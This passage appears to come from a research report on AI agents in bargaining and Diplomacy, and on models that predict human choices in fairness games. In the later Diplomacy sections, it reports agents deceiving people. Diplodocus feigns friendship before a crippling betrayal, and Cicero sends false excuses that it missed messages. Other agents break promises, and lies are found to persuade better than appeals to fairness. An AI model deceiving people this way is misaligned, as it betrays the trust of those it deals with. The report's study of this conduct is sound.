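The shares come from balanced subsets of 68 and 40 talks. GPT-5's lead on the property was statistically significant, but the students' lead on the job offer was not. GPT-5 reached deals with people in 133 of the 144 talks, or 92.4 percent, slightly below its 96.1 percent with other language models in a similar set of tasks.

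So GPT-5 took most of the surplus on the property without driving many students away. The students' share was almost the same as the average offer in ultimatum games, 40.4 percent, which people usually accept. The students also didn't know GPT-5's fallback, so they could not calculate how unequal the split was. And they were unusual negotiators, because such courses teach people to accept any deal that beats their fallback. People with less training might have walked away more often.

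Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, instead reduced players' earnings when they delayed agreement. Two players took turns proposing a division of 100 points, for up to three stages. Each stage of delay multiplied the first player's earnings by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. If both players were purely selfish, the first would open by offering the second 16 points, and she would accept. He could keep all 100 points in the third stage, which would be worth 100 × 0.6² = 36 to him after two delays. In the second stage, she would therefore have to offer him 60, also worth 36, and would keep 40, worth 16 to her.

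Participants bargained with a GPT-based agent or with another person, and pairs of people reached agreement no earlier than people paired with the agent. Participants offered more to people than to the agent, but they were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from either. They accepted unfair offers from the agent more readily if its earnings might go to another participant, which suggests that they cared about who would lose if they rejected the offer.

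Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang, in which people playing retailers bargained with language models playing suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people, but the models obtained higher wholesale prices when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

Tests among language models may give the wrong impression of what people will accept. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a buying model offered 350 dollars for an item, received a counteroffer of 375 and then lowered its offer. The selling model agreed to a deal anyway. A human seller would probably have expected the buyer to raise its offer.

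Developers can make a simulated partner more resistant. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests buyers against a model playing a stubborn seller. A small reward-trained buyer reached a deal in 40 percent of talks, compared with under 1 percent before training and 6.6 percent for the much stronger GPT-5.4. A stubborn seller is a harder test than an imitator that gives in, but a model told to be stubborn may not react to pressure as an annoyed person would. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) recommend combining many talks between models with smaller samples of human talks to correct for such differences.

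### What deal rates say about fairness

A low deal rate shows that an agent has misjudged what its partners will accept or understand, but not why they refused. People in the 2017 game could not see the agent's point values, so they could not have been reacting to a known inequality. Even if a person assumed the worst, that the agent would score the maximum of 10, a deal worth x points to her would have a utility of x − α(10 − x) under Fehr and Schmidt's formula. This is positive if x is above 10α/(1 + α), or 3.2 points at the average α of 0.467. Whether inequality aversion could explain a walk-away therefore depends on the last offer the person turned down, which a deal rate does not include.

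A more natural explanation is that people react to how the agent behaves. They may refuse a partner who never concedes, even when they would accept the same division after both sides had made concessions. That fits the mini-ultimatum games, where rejections depended on what else the proposer could have offered, and the success of the rule-following agent that made small concessions. A person might also hold out in the hope that the partner will give in first, and lose patience before that happens.

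The amount of money people lost by walking away is also uncertain. When Lewis and colleagues collected their dialogues, they paid 15 cents for each one and 5 cents more only for a perfect score of 10 points. If they paid the same in the trial, a person who could not reach that score lost no money by taking zero. Liao and colleagues found that this kind of pay encourages workers to finish quickly. But workers had to wait ten turns before they could quit, so a worker in a hurry would accept a bad offer instead. In the later self-play study, each point was worth 20 cents, so a person lost $1.20 by failing to agree on a 6-point deal.

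A high deal rate does not show that an agent is fair. GPT-5 took 60 percent of the surplus on the property and still closed nearly every deal, while the 2017 imitator closed most of its deals by conceding too much. Groups can also create similar total surpluses by bargaining differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of people and groups of language models trade coloured chips. People and GPT-4o created about the same total surplus. Vaccaro and Curhan note that the models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and had more proposals rejected.

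A developer who wants more deals would need to know which explanation applies. Shorter messages would help if people are misreading the agent, and small concessions would help if its stubbornness offends them. If people walk away because a failed negotiation costs them little, the same agent might do much better when more money is at stake.

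## Trials of Diplomacy agents with people

People who are fed up with a bargaining agent can walk away. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, they can also ally with someone else or join an attack on the agent. Researchers at Meta tested five Diplomacy agents with people. The one that learned the game without human data did much worse than the others, but not necessarily because people punished it for being unfair.

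### How the game works

Each player controls a European power in the years before the First World War and starts with three or four units, which are armies and fleets. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move, or support another unit, including another player's. Support strengthens an attack or defence, so players need one another's help to make progress.

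In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and no promise is binding. No-press Diplomacy, also called Gunboat Diplomacy, doesn't allow messages, so players can signal only through their orders.

If a game ends without a winner, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score 59, 33 and 8 percent. Seven equally good players would average one-seventh, or 14.3 percent.

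The scores always add up to 100 percent, so the game is zero-sum, like chess. But the guarantee that makes self-play safe in chess holds only for two-player games. With seven players, one player's loss isn't necessarily the agent's gain, and two players can coordinate to gain at a third's expense.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, explain how this coordination can fail. Two allies who attack a third player must agree on where to attack, which unit moves and which supports it. A support order has no effect unless it exactly matches the move. Each way of dividing the roles can be an equilibrium, but an agent that has learned one will fail to coordinate with partners who use another.

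### An agent that learned without human data

The agent in that paper, DORA, learned only by playing against itself. On each turn, it lists some promising orders for every player, computes an approximate equilibrium among them and plays its own orders from that equilibrium. The results improve its estimates of how good each position is and which orders are worth considering.

DORA first learned a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top players of this version, who could practise against it beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 percent as France, the harder side. Corrected for luck, its overall score was 78 percent. Because DORA only approximates an equilibrium, a program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90 percent of their games. But DORA was clearly better than the best people, without having learned anything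 from them.

The researchers then trained DORA on the seven-player game without messages and tested it against other programs, including DipNet, which imitates recorded human games, and SearchBot, which also learned from human games but plans one turn ahead. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
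| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

One DORA playing against six SearchBots scored below the 14.3 percent average, and one SearchBot playing against six DORAs was almost wiped out. Games between two DORA runs suggest that at least part of DORA's trouble is a mismatch with any group it did not train with, rather than a specific failure to understand people. Both runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. If they had learned compatible strategies, each should have scored about 14.3 percent against the other. They scored 7.5 and 3.2 percent, although neither had any reward for fairness or any human habits.

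Skill can make up for such a mismatch. DORA did well among DipNets, which are weak players, even though DipNets imitate people more directly than SearchBot does.

### Keeping an agent close to human play

One remedy is to penalize an agent for playing unlike a person. A method called piKL, which Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with a network that imitates human games and estimates the probability τ(a) that a person would choose each action a. It then assumes that every player picks a strategy π to maximize

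expected payoff − λ·D(π, τ), where D(π, τ) = Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two strategies are identical and grows as π favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets how much this matters. If Q(a) is the expected payoff of an action, the best strategy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose a player can support an ally, for an expected score of 0.20, or attack the ally, for 0.22, and that people in this position support the ally 90 percent of the time. If λ = 0.01, dividing both weights by their common factor leaves 0.9 for supporting and 0.1 × exp(0.02/0.01) = 0.74 for attacking. The player therefore attacks with probability 0.74/1.64, or 45 percent.

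| λ | Chance of attacking the ally |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

The larger λ is, the more an agent imitates people rather than maximizing reward. An agent can do better by using a larger λ to predict other players than to choose its own moves. If the agent is the ally who might be attacked, it can guard the border, which gains it nothing, or send the unit elsewhere, which gains 0.05 if the other player stays loyal and loses 0.10 if not. An agent that assumes its neighbour is purely selfish expects an attack and stays on guard. One that assumes a λ of 0.1 expects an attack only 12 percent of the time, so it sends the unit away. If people do behave this way, it gains 0.88 × 0.05 − 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.032 on average, which the first agent misses.

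When the agent chooses its own move, however, imitating people lowers its payoff. If it attacks its ally only 12 percent of the time when it has the chance, it earns about 0.018 less on average than if it always attacked. It therefore does best to rely on people's loyalty without being equally loyal itself, at least as long as its payoff estimates include what it later loses by betraying an ally.

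Bakhtin and colleagues used this idea in their 2022 agent, Diplodocus. It models each of the other players as equally likely to have a λ of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, rather than using a single value. This mixture covers people who mostly follow habit as well as people who mostly calculate. Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses a larger value to make its openings more varied and human-like.

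The penalty also applies during self-play, where it proved important. The researchers had another agent start from human play, but it was trained without the penalty. During training, its moves became less like those in recorded human games, as DORA's did. Diplodocus-High, which was trained with larger values of λ, became much stronger while still predicting human moves well.

### A tournament with 62 people

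The researchers tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games without messages between players. Sixty-two people took part, from beginners to experts, with six people and one agent in each game. The people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. They were paid by the hour, which gave them less reason to collude.

One of the agents, BRBot, approximates the best response to imitated humans. During training, its own λ was 0 and the other six players followed the imitation network. The table shows the agents' average scores with standard errors, and their ranks by a rating that accounts for their opponents' strength. The ranking covers the 43 people and agents who played at least five games.

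| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament's error margins are large. It does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, and it does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, because the 4-point difference between Diplodocus-High and BRBot has a standard error of nearly 6 points. A separate test against a mixed group of programs, with no human players, gave more precise results that support the order in the tournament. The two Diplodocus agents scored 28 and 29 percent, BRBot 18 percent and DORA 13 percent, each with an error of about 1 point.

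Weak training partners probably hurt BRBot's performance. People make fewer serious mistakes than the network that imitates them, so an agent trained against it learns to exploit errors that people seldom make. The negotiation agents in *Deal or No Deal?* had a similar problem because the imitator they trained against gave in too easily.

DORA scored 14 points below Diplodocus-High, a difference too large to be due to chance. But DORA has almost no generalization gap as defined earlier. Seven copies of DORA must average 14.3 percent because they share the whole score, so replacing six of them with people lowered DORA's score by only about 1 point. Its regret against these people is far larger, at least 14 points if Diplodocus-High's 27 percent is a fair estimate of what a good agent can score against them.

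Three expert players later reviewed some of each agent's games without knowing which agent was which. One thought DORA failed to "understand or account for vindictiveness", and mentioned a game in which it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another said DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it.

These comments are stronger evidence than the scores that DORA failed to anticipate retaliation. But the experts also criticized its openings, defence and easily avoidable blunders, which would have hurt it among selfish players too. One expert called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, but all three chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the partner they would most like.

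### Adding conversation

Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues also presented in 2022, plays the full game with messages. Its imitation network predicts each player's orders from the board and that player's conversation with Cicero. A version of piKL then adjusts these predictions toward orders that would benefit the player. Cicero again uses a smaller λ for its own orders than for its predictions.

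Cicero plans its own orders and the orders it will try to get the other player to give. A language model trained on about 40,000 human games then writes messages that fit this plan. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

The researchers illustrate the effect of conversation with a position in which Cicero, playing France, has offered England peace. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85 percent confidence that England will retreat. If England replies that France has been fighting it all game and can't be trusted, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90 percent. Cicero can therefore anticipate a stated grudge without any concept of resentment, presumably because people who write such messages often attack.

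Cicero played 40 games in an online league with 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was an agent. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

This is a strong result, but it does not show that Cicero was good at handling human relationships. Its planner accounted for a message's effect on the current turn but not on the relationship over the rest of the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a 2025 paper by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, cites an analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy, not better communication. The league also allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, and people might have noticed more of Cicero's mistakes if they had had more time.

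### Work since 2025

Recent research has reduced the data needed to train Diplomacy agents, but has added little about how people respond to them. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model to play the strategies that piKL computes, using 1.5 percent as much training data as Cicero. In games without messages against a mix of programs, the model scored 23.0 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for Cicero and 5.7 percent for DORA. All the agents played without their usual planning step to save time. The result shows that a language model can learn this style of play from fairly little data, but not that it would beat Cicero in a game with people.

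Duffy and colleagues had language models play the full game against one another without any special training. Another model judged whether four of the players kept their promises. On average, these players broke between 35 and 51 percent of them. They broke most promises to support someone or join an attack, but far fewer promises to stay neutral. Some of these may have been mistakes rather than betrayals, because the models often gave invalid orders and the judge counted failures to act as broken promises.

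In another experiment, which involved no people, a model had to win over six hostile players, all controlled by the small language model Mistral Small. Appeals to fairness achieved little, while lies and apologies worked better. An agent that learned to negotiate with these players might stop appealing to fairness, which could be a mistake with people.

Language models also write differently from human players. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared how often each used eight tactics, such as apologizing, building rapport and discussing moves. Fine-tuning the models on 18,420 messages from successful human players narrowed the difference, though the models still fell short on offering reassurance and sharing personal thoughts. The fine-tuned models did not play any games, so we do not know whether more human-like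 messages would earn them more cooperation.

### Mismatched conventions and unfair treatment

An agent can do badly with people because of a convention mismatch, where the agent and the person expect different moves from each other. If one ally attacks in the north and the other sends support to the south, both lose, and both would rather have coordinated. In a fairness mismatch, the person understands what the agent is doing, objects to it, and gives up some of their own payoff to stop or punish it.

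The games between the two DORA runs are a good example of a convention mismatch, since neither agent had any reason to object to unfair treatment. We can't tell how much of DORA's regret against people has the same cause. We can't tell from Diplodocus's success either, because its imitation network learned from games in which people followed conventions, held grudges and took revenge, and it could have picked up any of these habits.

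The two kinds of mismatch can overlap. In the earlier example, a proposer used to offering 10 meets a responder used to insisting on 50. Their conventions differ, but most people would also say the responder had rejected an unfair offer. If people use fairness norms to choose among equilibria, as Binmore and Swierzbinski believe, learning the local convention includes learning what people consider fair. But a responder who rejects 10 in a single round still gives up money, so the agent has to predict more than which convention applies.

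Costly punishment is hard to identify in Diplomacy because revenge often benefits the player who takes it. A player who attacks a traitor may capture supply centres or discourage another betrayal. Experienced players also join forces to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. This resembles a dislike of inequality, but selfish players would do the same, because everyone else gets nothing when one player wins.

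The most suggestive evidence about trust is an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In a game without messages, Diplodocus moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when this had no tactical use, which looked like an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left some territory exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

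Cicero's filters had a similar effect on its conversations. When Cicero planned something that an ally would dislike, the filters tended to reject every honest message, so it sent nothing. On the next turn, it would often apologize and say that it had not seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra recalls that players often forgave it and kept cooperating, as long as it did not use the excuse repeatedly with the same person. An ally who missed a message seems to have had no chance to act on it, so this fits the mini-ultimatum games, in which responders were more willing to accept a poor offer when the proposer had no better option.

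These are one person's memories, and nobody tested how the same players would have reacted without the apology. A better test would compare people's choices in similar positions after different histories. If people were more likely to attack a neighbour who had betrayed them than a loyal one, even when attacking lowered their own expected score, they would be giving up score to punish. The Cicero team's collection of 125,261 online games might contain enough such positions. Researchers could use a network like Cicero's to estimate how much each attack lowered the attacker's expected score, though they would first have to check that the estimates included the benefits of deterring another betrayal.

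## Statistical and machine-learned models that predict human play

Diplodocus did well among people without sharing their loyalties because it had a model of how they play. A bargaining agent could likewise keep maximizing its own payoff by learning from data how people respond to each offer and making the one that earns it the most. Researchers can now predict people's choices in many games quite accurately, but the largest data sets contain little or nothing about rejected offers and costly punishment.

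### Noisy choices and levels of reasoning

In a quantal response model, people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of choosing option a is proportional to

exp(λ·u(a)),

where u(a) is what the person expects the option to be worth. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very large λ she always picks the best option. (In the piKL formula, λ works the other way round.)

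This model predicts some rejections even by people who care only about money. Accepting 20 out of 100 is worth 20 more than rejecting it, so at λ = 0.05 a responder accepts with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 percent. Accepting a positive offer is always worth more than rejecting it, so predicted acceptance never falls below 50 percent. But Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, cite a finding that people accept offers of a tenth of the money only about 10 percent of the time.

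Using Fehr and Schmidt's utility instead of money improves the prediction. With the average α of 0.467, accepting 10 out of 100 gives the responder a utility of −27.4, and predicted acceptance falls to 20 percent.

Other models limit how far people think ahead. Level-0 players choose at random or follow a rule of thumb, level-1 players choose the best response to level 0, level-2 players the best response to level 1, and so on. The predictions depend heavily on what level 0 does. Suppose a level-0 responder picks her minimum acceptable offer at random between 1 and 100. An offer of x then earns x(100 − x)/100 on average, so a level-1 proposer offers 50. If the level-0 responder instead tosses a coin to decide whether to accept, whatever the offer, a level-1 proposer offers 1.

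Researchers have therefore tried more realistic rules for level 0. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) lists several, such as aiming for the largest possible payoff, the largest total for both players or the most equal outcome. The last rule treats fairness as a first reaction, made without considering what the other player will do.

### Neural networks on matrix games

In a matrix game, both players choose at the same time, and a table shows what each earns from every combination of choices. In 2016, Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown introduced GameNet, a neural network that predicts people's choices from this table. Its first layers learn level-0 behaviour from data, and later layers add steps of strategic reasoning.

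d'Eon and colleagues proved that GameNet's first layers can reason strategically themselves, so they don't necessarily represent level-0 behaviour. They built a network whose first layers cannot do this, because it combines the two players' payoffs in each cell into a single number before doing anything else. Without the later layers, their network predicted much worse than GameNet. With them, the two did equally well. People therefore do seem to reason about each other in these games, but a network's accuracy does not show which of its parts captures that reasoning.

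*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger data set of 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in the United States. The participants played 2,416 computer-generated games with two options per player. Each person played 20 games against changing opponents, with no feedback between games. The researchers fitted each model to most of the games and tested it on others. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing an option.

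| Model | Typical error (percentage points) | Squared correlation with actual shares |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 50% | 29.6 | 0.00 |
| Nash equilibrium | 40.3 | 0.22 |
| Two levels of reasoning, with noise and risk aversion | 13.5 | 0.79 |
| Similar model, with a neural network adjusting it to each game | 9.8 | 0.89 |
| Neural network alone | 8.5 | 0.92 |

Nash equilibrium had a larger error than guessing 50 percent every time. The neural network was close to the best possible result. Only about 39 people made each choice, so even a perfect model would have a typical error of about 6.6 points from chance alone. The adjusted model did well in a follow-up with 500 new games and about 1,000 new people, with a typical error of 9 points.

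None of these games lets a player reject an offer or punish someone after seeing what they did. The behavioural models in the table also assume that people value only their own payoffs, so any sacrifice for fairness counts as a mistake. Zhu and colleagues built an index of what makes choices noisy, and its largest weight is on how far a player's best possible payoff exceeds the other player's. They interpret the index as a measure of difficulty, and it correlates with slower choices and lower confidence, though only weakly (0.23 and 0.24 in the follow-up). But some players with an advantage may have given up money on purpose to avoid getting too far ahead, and the models would have counted those choices as noise.

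Neural networks can also predict repeated play. In *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, Kolumbus and Noti (2019) used them to predict each player's next move in games that were not in the training data. The networks were more accurate than established behavioural models, but when they had only a few rounds of play as input, they also needed information about the game's payoffs. An agent that has just met someone would likewise have few rounds to predict from.

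### Centaur, a language model trained on experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers rewrote 160 experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people.

They tested it on new tasks and on people who were not in its training data. The table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the choices people made.

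| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | None tested |

Centaur also predicted choices well in six further types of experiment, including some economic games. But *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists scores for 40 types of task, and none is an ultimatum game or a game with punishment. Binz and colleagues still want to add economic games, among other subjects, to the training data. They also say the data have a strong WEIRD bias.

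Centaur's advantage may be smaller when an agent meets a stranger. In the main tests, its input included each person's earlier choices in the same experiment. When the researchers removed this history on two tasks, Centaur only matched the specialized models. A responder in a single ultimatum game has no history for Centaur to use.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting the next choice is much easier than simulating a whole session. Suppose a person receives 20 offers and rejects only the two low ones, which come at separate points. A rule that predicts she will always repeat her last answer is wrong only four times, but an agent cannot use it to predict how she would respond to a lower offer.

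To test this, Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play with its own choices as the history. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting task outside its training data, it made more errors than people did and predicted people's choices less well than a specialized model did.

The switching test has a weakness, since Namazova and colleagues took their comparison data from a simple learning model rather than from people. Their other tests used human data. On one of these tasks, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people, but Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not improve during a game as people's do. Both results can be true, because players can have similar average earnings even if their play develops differently.

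*Not Even Wrong* (2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) both question Centaur on the separate ground that predicting behaviour does not explain how people think. An agent that only needs a forecast can ignore this objection while conditions stay the same. But if conditions change, a model that predicted correctly without capturing how people think may fail.

Two papers are more favourable. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) concludes that models like Centaur can handle new kinds of task to some extent, but recommends checking them continually against new human data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur's simulated choices useful for discovering theories about how people choose between options with several features. It suggests this worked because the task was close to Centaur's training data, people received no feedback, and each choice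 was independent of the last. An ultimatum game played once meets the last two conditions but probably not the first.

Language models without such fine-tuning have simulated rejections with mixed results. Sreedhar and Chilton had copies of GPT-4 play greedy and fair characters in five-round ultimatum games, and judged 87.5 percent of the games consistent with human behaviour. But their standard was loose, since a greedy proposer passed if it opened with any offer below half. According to *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, GPT-3.5 recommended rejecting unfair offers at most 10 percent of the time, while people rejected them up to 40 percent of the time. An agent that used this advice to predict human responses would offer too little.

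### From a prediction to an offer

To use any of these models, an agent needs a predicted chance of acceptance p(x) for each offer x. With 100 to divide, it then makes the offer with the highest value of

(100 − x)·p(x).

People rarely make low offers, so the data contain little evidence of how often others would accept them. The invented acceptance rates from the start of the report illustrate the problem. Suppose a developer has data only on offers of 40 and 50, which people accept 95 and 100 percent of the time. The developer fits a quantal response model in which responders care only about money, choosing λ so that the model exactly matches the acceptance rate for offers of 40. A second model is the same except that responders have an α of 0.467.

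| Offer | Actual acceptance | Predicted, money only | Predicted, with α | Expected earnings, money only | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 52% | 1% | 51.3 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 20% | 68% | 7% | 60.9 | 18 |
| 20 | 50% | 81% | 32% | 65.1 | 40 |
| 30 | 75% | 90% | 75% | 63.1 | 52.5 |
| 40 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 57 | 57 |
| 50 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 48.8 | 50 |

Both models fit the available data to within 3 percentage points. But an agent using the money-only model offers 20 and earns 40 instead of the expected 65.1, for a regret of 17. With the second model, the agent is still selfish, but it offers 40 and its regret is zero.

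The second model also underestimates acceptance of low offers, by 18 points at an offer of 20. This error does no harm because the agent would have avoided that offer anyway. The agent loses money when the model overestimates acceptance.

In *There's Something about a Fair Split*, 50 people played games similar to the mini-ultimatum games. They rejected an 8/2 split 22.3 percent of the time when the proposer had no alternative and 47.3 percent of the time when the alternative was an equal split. An agent that learns only from the first situation would estimate that an 8/2 offer earns 0.777 × 8 = 6.2 on average, and would choose it over offering half. When an equal split is available, the 8/2 offer earns 0.527 × 8 = 4.2 on average, less than the 5 the agent would almost certainly get by offering half.

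### How optimization finds errors

More flexible models can avoid assuming the wrong shape for the acceptance curve, but they make other mistakes when data are scarce. Suppose people accept each offer from 5 to 14 just 20 percent of the time, and the agent has seen three responses to each of these ten offers. The chance that at least two of three people accepted a given offer is 10.4 percent. If they did, the agent estimates acceptance at 67 percent or more and expects to earn more from that offer than the 57 it could earn by offering 40.

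Any one of these offers is therefore unlikely to mislead the agent. But the agent compares all ten, and the chance that at least one looks too good is 1 − 0.896¹⁰, or 67 percent. When one does, the agent chooses it and earns 17 to 19. Even if the predictions are correct on average, the agent will tend to pick an offer whose acceptance it has overestimated. BRBot may have had a similar problem in Diplomacy, where it learned to exploit mistakes that people seldom make.

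A test on typical human offers would not reveal these errors, because it would include few low offers. Developers could instead have responders accept or reject offers chosen at random from the whole range. They could also have the agent estimate acceptance cautiously where data are scarce, or keep its offers close to those people normally make.

None of this makes up for populations missing from the data. More data from the United States, for example, would not prepare an agent to play with people in Muscat or Riyadh.

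### People who know they are training an AI

People may also behave differently because they know a machine will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from another person and half from an AI. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did, but not more of the higher offers.

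These participants might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. A second experiment therefore added a third group, who learned that only other people would meet the AI. This group also rejected more low offers than the control group, and about as many as those training an AI for themselves. In this experiment, both training groups also rejected some of the higher offers more often than the control group did, apparently because of the $4 offers.

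Participants gave up little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $2 cost them 10 cents if that round counted, or about 0.4 cents on average. They might have been less willing to teach fairness with more money at stake. In every round, they also saw a picture of a webcam and a message reminding them that an AI was learning from their choices, which may have led them to think they should teach it something.

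*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same effect across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI kept rejecting more unfair offers when they played again, even though the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, though people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices.

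In these experiments, rejecting low offers could teach an AI to make better ones. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the AI's role in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by having participants train an AI that would respond to offers. Accepting low offers would have earned participants more immediately and could have taught the AI to accept their own low offers later. They still rejected unfair offers, which is hard to explain as an attempt to earn more.

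The effect on the agent depends on which offers people reject more often. More rejections of offers of 10 or 20 out of 100 would not change the best offer in the table, because those offers already earn less than an offer of 40. But if acceptance of 40 falls below 83 percent in the training data, 50 will look like the better offer and the agent will choose it. If ordinary customers would still accept 40 at the usual rate, the agent will then earn 7 less per game than it would by offering 40.

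The agent might never discover this error, because if it always offers half, everyone accepts and it never learns whether they would also accept 40. If it offered too little, people would refuse and it could correct its estimate. Testing it on other participants from the same study would not reveal the error, since they also knew that they were training an AI.

But the control group may not be a better guide to how the agent's customers will behave. If a company tells customers that its agent learns from their choices, they may reject offers as often as Treiman and colleagues' trainers did, and 50 could then be the best offer. The developer should therefore collect data from people who have been told what future customers will be told about the agent.

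## Tests of language models in fairness and punishment games

An agent that learns only from payoffs learns that people refuse low offers by having its own refused. A language model can learn this from text, because developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing, which includes arguments about fairness, stories of revenge and papers on the ultimatum game. They then train it further with rewards, but these usually depend on how people rate its answers or whether it solves problems correctly, not on what it earns in a game.

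A language model might therefore play fairly without ever having lost a deal. It might also play selfishly, since its training text also includes the prediction that players will be selfish. Researchers test this by describing a game in a prompt and recording the model's choices. Most of these tests involve no human partner and no real money.

### Six models divide a sum

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to divide sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model played for itself in some prompts and advised a person in others. The prompts described the other player as either a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig ran each version 50 times and also asked the models for the smallest share they would accept as responders.

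| Model | Average offer | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns in the models' answers. Some maximize payoffs, as most of GPT-5 mini's do. Some resemble human play, with offers near half. In others, the model gives away more than half, which people rarely do.

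A single model can show more than one pattern. When DeepSeek R1 played for itself, it offered a person half at every stake, but its typical offer to another AI fell from 54 percent of $10 to 6 percent of $10,000. Llama 3.3 offered about 90 percent of $10 when it played for itself and about 20 percent when it advised a person. Four of the six models offered smaller shares as the sum grew, whereas the share people offer hardly changes.

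GPT-5 mini offered people about 18 percent when it played for itself. When it advised one person on what to offer another, it recommended less than 4 percent. A responder with the average human α would refuse both offers, because her minimum is about 24 percent.

### Guarding against rejection

The models also had to give a reason for each offer. They often described rejection as the main danger and recommended conceding more to avoid it, especially when the responder's preferences were unknown. They usually presented fairness as a way to get the offer accepted. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite has made some of them too generous.

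Confusion may also partly explain the high offers. The two models with the highest average offers, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, are also the two smallest. Some of the reasons models gave contained plain mistakes, such as calling the game zero-sum or claiming that a very generous split was a Nash equilibrium. Offers above half also make little sense as a way to avoid rejection, because people almost always accept half.

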